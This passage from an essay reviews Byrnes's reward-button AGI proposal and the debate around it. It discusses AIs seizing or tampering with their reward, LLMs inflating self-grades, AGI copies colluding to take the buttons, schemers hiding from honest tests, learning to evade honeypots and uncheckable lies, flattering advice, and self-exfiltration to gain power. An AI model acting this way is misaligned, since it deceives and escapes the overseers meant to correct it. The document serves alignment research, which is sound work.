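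The uncertainty comes from how the AGI learned its desire. During training, a willing person always pressed one particular button, and reward followed. Because the person, the willingness and the button's movement always occurred together, the value function could have attached most of the value to any of them. This makes no difference while the operator is in charge. But an AGI in control of the world could choose among them, and its choice would depend on how its value function generalized to situations unlike any in training. The value function would adjust if the results were worse than expected, but the AGI might already have killed people by then.

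Byrnes adds that the plan seems to carry very little "s-risk", the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering. Skade found this ironic right after a description of an AGI forcing humans to press a button forever. Byrnes replied that people usually use the term for something like 10^40 person-years of torture across a large region of space. He wrote that trillions of person-years might still qualify, but billions probably wouldn't and could be called "very very bad" instead. Skade, who had been using the term for the expected amount of suffering, accepted most of this but admitted having pictured 10^40 humans pressing buttons.

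The disagreement was mostly about a word, but it shows a tension in Byrnes's position. He can't say whether the AGI would want people to press the button. If it did, and always wanted more presses, it might have a reason to create a great many people. His confidence seems reasonable if machines would do just as well, since they would need fewer resources to press buttons on that scale.

### Formal models of the problem

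Before Byrnes's post, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discussed a reward button in *Embedded Agency*. In their example, programmers press the button when AIXI does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. It weighs every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, although no real computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that AIXI would try to take control of the button, because this would bring more reward than pleasing the programmers. It might behave well throughout training and seize control only after release.

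They also consider putting the button inside the agent, as a box that issues rewards and punishes attempts to modify it. A sufficiently capable agent that wanted high output from the box would still have a motive to hack it. The agent loses that motive if it instead uses the current box to score the predicted outcome of each plan. The current box gives a low score to a future in which someone has hacked it, so the agent rejects any plan that leads to that future.

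Byrnes's AGI also judges plans by its present value function, so he expects it to leave the wire behind the button alone. But this protects only what the agent's present values favor. The developers have taught this AGI to value presses, so a plan to seize the button can score very well. Demski and Garrabrant find a related problem in agents that try to satisfy human preferences. Such an agent might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug, because their preferences would then be easier to satisfy.

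*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between changing the reward function and feeding it misleading information. Taking the button is closer to the second, because the code stays the same but a press no longer means that the operator approves of the work.

They illustrate both problems with an agent that pushes objects around a grid and is supposed to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that change how much reward it gets for each kind of object. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent makes both diamonds and rocks rewarding, then collects both. In another version, the agent can in effect stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens and collect reward for those.

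Everitt and colleagues propose a different remedy for each. An ordinary agent tries to maximize the sum over future times t of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function's settings at time t, so it can gain by changing the settings. An agent planning at time k could instead maximize the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), which evaluates every future state using the settings at time k. If it also ignores how new settings would change its later behavior, it neither tampers with the settings nor stops the user from correcting them. If it takes that effect into account, it may protect its current settings from correction, even when they are wrong.

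One remedy for misleading information is to base reward on what the agent believes instead of what the camera shows. An agent that knows the camera is showing only pictures of diamonds would then get no reward. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

These results support Byrnes's worry, though Everitt and colleagues say only that an ordinary agent "may" have a reason to tamper, because their method can rule out such a reason but can't prove one exists. Their remedies don't fix the plan as he describes it. An AGI rewarded for believing that the operator has pressed the button could still force the operator to press it. The developers could instead reward it for believing that the work was honest and useful, which would make the button unnecessary, but they would have to specify what that meant, a problem that Everitt and colleagues leave open.

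### An experiment with language models

There are few experiments on the subject. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence.

Each model trained under three conditions. In the control condition, its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the "Honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, its own grade was the reward. Africa and Ting had proved that if cheating always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r, a lower amount, then cheating earns at least 1 − r more. They therefore expected models in the Selfgrade condition to give themselves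 high grades.

Controlling the reward did inflate the models' grades, most clearly on summaries. Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average grade on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so much of the inflation was existing overconfidence, and control of the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, the gap under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can exploit its reward without giving up the task.

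The experiment shows that training can teach a model to exploit a reward channel already open to it, but gives little evidence about an AGI trying to open a closed one. The models had no operator to deceive or security to get past, and could cheat just by writing a high number. The training method was also model-free, so the models needn't have wanted high grades in the sense that Byrnes's AGI wants button presses. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist cheating or do it more subtly.

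An older experiment on rats is closer to Byrnes's comparison with drugs. Everitt and colleagues describe how researchers put electrodes in the brain's pleasure center and let the rats trigger them by pressing a button. The rats pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. The experiment shows how strong such a desire can become once an animal controls the source of the pleasure, but these rats did not have to take the button from anyone.

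### Whether the arrangement is cruel

Byrnes also asks whether it would be wrong to treat an AGI like this. Getting a person addicted to a drug and then supplying it only in return for obedience would be cruel, and his first reaction is that the button is probably cruel too. He expects brain-like AGI to have a fairly clear claim to consciousness and moral consideration. He still dislikes the plan but is now less sure it is wrong, because an AGI might differ from a human addict. He doesn't know whether developers could make it look forward to presses without being very distressed when none came.

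The AGI's learning rule gives some reason for doubt, because withholding an expected press would produce a negative error, and the AGI can't correct its mistakes without such errors. Nobody knows whether these errors would feel like anything, and a signal that lowers a rating isn't necessarily painful. Operators would at least cause fewer of them by keeping their promises. But the plan also has the developers switch off the AGI's competing drives, which Byrnes likened to depression, so the AGI would have little else to enjoy while it waited.

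Byrnes takes some comfort in knowing that the arrangement can't last, because if it is a moral tragedy, it will be a short one. But he expects it to end with the AGI taking control. If the operators disconnected the button before then, the AGI would keep wanting presses for some time unless they also reset its value function or shut it down.

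## Asking the AGI to solve alignment, or hiding the button from it

Byrnes doesn't expect the button to control an AGI for long, but he considers whether it could work long enough to be useful. The operator would ask the AGI for a better alignment plan and promise to press the button if the plan looked good. Security would then only have to hold until people could switch to the new plan. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes warns that the AGI might write a plan that convinces the operator but doesn't work, or might find it easier to brainwash the operator or seize the button than to do the research.

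### A debate between two copies

Security measures could delay the AGI from seizing the button. To catch bad plans, Byrnes suggests a debate between two copies of the AGI, in which one proposes a plan and the other explains what is wrong with it. The operator presses the button of whichever copy is more convincing, so the critic has a reason to point out flaws that the operator would have missed. Byrnes says debate interests him more in this setting than it used to.

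He still thinks it would fail, because solving alignment and explaining the solution to a person is harder than, say, talking someone into giving the AGI internet access. The copies compete for each press, but both would gain from controlling the buttons, and so would an AGI acting as judge.

Suppose each copy expects to win half of the next 100 debates, which would bring it 50 presses. Seizing the buttons would bring each copy 10,000, and a failed attempt would end the presses for good. If the copies value every press equally, a joint attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The operator could reward a copy for exposing the other's plot, but if the plot had a 90% chance of success, the reward would have to be worth more than 9,000 presses.

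### Whether people can check alignment research

An operator can see a billion dollars in a bank account, but Byrnes doubts that people can recognize a good alignment plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known researchers, disagree strongly about what a good plan would look like, so at least some experts must have been convinced by bad arguments. Outsiders find it very hard to tell who is right. Byrnes agrees with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose essay against research on AI control focuses on this problem.

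A commenter in the April 2025 discussion called this their biggest disagreement with Byrnes. They thought that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. This gap is a big part of why researchers can have good taste, since they can often recognize a good answer they couldn't have come up with.

Good evidence supports the commenter on problems where results can be measured. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. Their best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But those agents had a score to measure their progress. A plan for a superintelligence has to work on an AI that could take over if the plan failed, so people can't safely test it under the conditions that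 matter most. They would have to judge such a plan by arguments, and in that case Byrnes's worry seems well founded.

Byrnes restated this point in July 2026 in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If an AGI wants people to be pleased with its answer in the short term, it will try to persuade them whether or not the answer is correct. He thinks an AGI that wants them to be pleased in the long term is even worse, because it could take over the world and brainwash them into being pleased.

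One commenter on the July post thought risk-averse AIs would avoid the problem. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed training AIs to prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. The commenter believed people could trust such AIs even with work that is hard to check.

Byrnes replied with an example. A company asks its AI how to stop a rival's dangerous AI from destroying everyone, and pays the AI $500 if it likes the advice. The AI can rebel, give appealing advice that won't work, or give honest advice that the company might reject. Suppose the AI rates total control at 1, payment followed by safety at 0.99, and destruction without payment at 0. If rebellion has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 0.5, while honest advice with an 80% chance of acceptance is worth 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79.

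The AI's best choice then depends on how much it cares about the $500. If it rates being paid and then destroyed at 0.9, appealing advice is a better choice than honesty. If it rates that outcome at 0.1, honesty is better unless the chance of a successful rebellion exceeds 79%. Byrnes argued that making the AI value a guaranteed payment more highly can't solve both problems, because it discourages rebellion but encourages flattery. The commenter answered that people could let the AI act without their approval, so it wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Byrnes objected that the AI could then leave.

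### The case for AIs that seek reward

The commenter who suggested making an AI care only about its current task (roughly an episode, the set of actions that share a reward) was more hopeful about this intermediate stage. They thought AIs trained to seek reward in this way might be less likely to scheme for long-term goals.

Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026) develops this idea for AIs trained in roughly the current way. A fitness-seeker wants to do well in training, or something closely tied to that, such as high reward on the current episode. A schemer also tries to do well in training, but only because this helps it achieve some long-term goal. If an episode is short, a fitness-seeker that wants high reward on it has little to gain from a takeover it couldn't finish in time.

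A reward-seeker may also be easier to detect. Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker doesn't care what happens after the episode, so it should set its reward to the maximum even though the developers may then decide not to deploy it. A schemer would have reason to decline and stay hidden. The test can fail if the AI doesn't believe the developers.

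Some fitness-seekers might care about even less than an episode. In basic reinforcement learning, an action taken at time t becomes more likely in proportion to its return:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r is again the reward and γ the discount factor. An AI that wanted only a high return on its current action would find it very hard to take over, because it would have to do so in one action or ensure that its later actions continued the takeover. But another kind of fitness-seeker, an "influence-seeker", wants to remain the AI that developers use and would give up reward to avoid exposure. Mallen warns that developers who keep training away the misbehavior they notice could end up with influence-seekers or schemers instead.

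In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen calls fitness-seekers "notably safer" than classic schemers in many ways. They often want things that people can easily provide, and a reward-seeker would report another's misbehavior if rewarded for it. But these motives may not last. An AI that wants reward now has little reason to preserve that desire, so a small long-term goal could prevail once the AI reflects on what it wants. One copy of the AI could then pass the goal to others through shared memory.

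These arguments make a seizure less likely but don't improve the research. Mallen expects fitness-seekers to produce "Potemkin work", which looks impressive wherever people might check it and may be poor everywhere else. He thinks this would hurt safety research more than work on making AI more capable, where experiments show fairly quickly whether performance has improved.

It is also unclear whether a brain-like AGI would care only about the current episode. In a comment on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Rohin argued that each reward responds to actions within some limited period, so training should encourage a secret grab for power only if it leads to reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that no such limit applies to brain-like AGI, because people judge plans by how good the predicted consequences seem. He gave the example of his ten-year-old,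 who has a 30-year career plan.

Byrnes's example shows that a planner can look beyond the period its rewards have covered, though it doesn't show that every planner will. Another commenter expected companies to lengthen the period to a year or even ten years, because many of the most valuable tasks take that long.

### Rewarding the AGI out of its sight

Byrnes's other fix is to hide the button from the AGI. He thinks people should throw the whole approach "in the incinerator", but offers this as a more modest change. In his example, the AGI writes and sends an email. The operators sometimes then pause the AGI, read the email and score it. When they restart the AGI, the score goes straight into its reward channel. The AGI doesn't notice the pause, and it never sees anyone reach for a button or frown at its work.

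If the AGI can't see the button being pressed, its last experience before the reward is sending the email, so its value function learns to rate sending good emails highly. Byrnes compares this to the satisfaction of swallowing food when hungry. The AGI would come to like the work for its own sake, much as Turner's robot came to like tidying.

A commenter on the button post thought this would be safer, because someone who writes books for money would rather have the money without the writing, while someone who enjoys writing has no such reason to cheat. Byrnes agreed that an AGI that wanted to follow instructions for their own sake would be much better than one that wanted button presses, but he thought such an AGI would be harder to make than the commenter assumed.

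The commenter then suggested that, by the time the AGI found out about the hidden reward, it would already value the work and want to keep those values. Byrnes also expects AGIs to protect their values, but he doubts that these would be the right ones. He thinks the AGI would learn to value seeming to complete the task, and would learn that getting caught misbehaving is bad. In December 2025, he made a similar prediction in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, writing that if someone secretly rewarded a robot whenever they noticed it following rules, it would develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules".

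### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. The email score is behaviorist because the operators judge what the AGI wrote, without access to what it was thinking. Hiding the score from the AGI doesn't help the operators spot a lie.

Suppose the operators give a reward of 1 to an email that seems honest and useful and −1 to one they know contains a lie, and that they catch 90% of lies. On average, a lie earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the AGI may start by disliking lies. But suppose the lies that get through are all about things the operators can't check. Once the AGI can recognize these, it can predict a reward of 1 for them and −1 for the rest, which is more accurate than predicting −0.8 for every lie. Its value function will then tend to rate an uncheckable lie as highly as an honest email.

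Byrnes expects this to grow into something much worse than lying in emails. In his main example, an AGI in a lab would want to send a secret copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power, if it were sure of getting away with it. A powerful helper outside the lab could help the original AGI get more of almost anything it wanted. Byrnes doesn't claim that the AGI would ever have the chance to do this.

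One possible defense is a honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave that developers secretly watch. They could punish the AGI whenever it misbehaved, hoping it would stop wanting to escape. Byrnes compares the AGI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. One day a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take the other prisoners to a country that won't send them back. If punishment had removed his desire to escape, he would stay and wait for the police to lock him up again, which Byrnes finds absurd.

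He makes the same point with scones. Someone who likes good scones and buys a bad one looks more carefully at the next one, rather than concluding that all scones are bad. An AGI caught by a honeypot would similarly get better at telling real opportunities from fake ones.

The prisoner example shows that punishment can leave an existing desire intact, but the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. An AGI trained to write emails might have no desire to escape. To explain where that desire would come from, Byrnes describes a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then decides that going to outer space would be wonderful too. Similarly, an AGI rewarded for small violations that nobody noticed could come to like the idea of much larger ones. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how the AGI would generalize, and Byrnes says such generalization is hard to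 predict.

Rohin raised a different objection, that the overseers don't have to catch everything as long as the AGI can't systematically exploit what they miss. In the email example, if the operators missed a random 10% of lies, the AGI couldn't learn which kinds of lie were safe, and no lie would seem worth the risk. Rohin also complained that Byrnes assumed a hostile AI would be perfect while any AI helping the overseers would be flawed.

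Byrnes had also argued that AI helpers would be schemers themselves. Rohin answered that trustworthy people could oversee the first AI, which could then help oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. Byrnes agreed that this answered what he had written, though he rejects the approach for other reasons. He revised the post to concede that AI helpers might keep an AGI from moving gradually from small deceptions to large ones. He still holds that any helper will miss something, and that this is enough to teach the AGI to avoid getting caught. Rohin's point about random misses weakens that step, so Byrnes's argument gives better support for a serious risk than for his claim that these reward functions are "doomed".

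Another commenter proposed a reward function that penalizes uncertainty about unfamiliar outcomes. It would estimate how good an outcome is, then subtract five standard deviations of that estimate. A strange plan with an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would score 10 − 15 = −5. If a safe experiment reduced the standard deviation to 1, the same plan would score 5. This could discourage reckless schemes without ruling out new ideas, as Byrnes had objected simpler penalties would. But it would do little about a well-hidden lie, because the email would look ordinary and the uncertainty would be low.

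### Rewards that depend on the AGI's thoughts

If developers can't learn enough from the AGI's outward behavior, they might try interpretability, the study of what is happening inside an AI. Byrnes doesn't see how this would make the button plan work. Evidence that the AGI was trying to escape would only confirm what he already expects. It could still be a valuable warning, but shutting the AGI down would also end its work. If developers could use interpretability to change what the AGI wants, they would hardly need the button, and Byrnes regards that as a different plan.

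Byrnes prefers a reward function that responds to the AGI's thoughts, as he believes part of the human reward function does. His main example is "Approval Reward", which he thinks comes from cells in the hypothalamus. Someone talking to a friend, Zoe, feels good if Zoe seems pleased with them and bad if she doesn't. Eventually the same reward also responds when Zoe is away and they only imagine what she would think. A person may then feel ashamed just from considering a lie that nobody could ever discover.

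Byrnes uses "Approval Reward" to explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. He estimates that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce social norms for their own sake. He distinguishes Approval Reward from "Sympathy Reward", which makes other people's pleasure feel good. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Adding Approval Reward would give it reasons to respect what they wanted.

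Byrnes doesn't know how to put Approval Reward into code, and in December 2025 he had "strong concerns" that it wouldn't work on an AGI. One commenter had deliberately changed whose approval they imagined, from an abstract person to a fictional character they had chosen, and found that they felt proud of selfish acts. An AGI might be able to do this more thoroughly. Another commenter pointed out that an AGI could learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity earned the reward. Byrnes partly agreed. He noted that curiosity rewards, which he believes make alignment harder, also depend on what an agent is thinking.

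His July 2026 post adds several worries. The AGI might care about the wrong things, treating people as most people treat bacteria, or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its honesty might depend on a small chance of getting caught, and that chance would disappear as it became more powerful. Its desire for particular outcomes might gradually overcome its pride in behaving well. After arguing both sides, Byrnes concludes that good motives could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up correctly.

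Even with Approval Reward, the AGI could learn to care about appearances. Byrnes thinks that if it wants a particular person's approval, seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the person reacts to how the AGI comes across. He therefore hopes to start from a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding. He believes that in people like himself, these grow into pride in working out the truth and telling others.

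He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found, including things they didn't want to hear. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is his favorite because every alternative he can think of seems worse. The plan again relies on an AGI for help, but he thinks people would first have to solve most of technical alignment themselves, including how to make the AGI care about telling them the truth.
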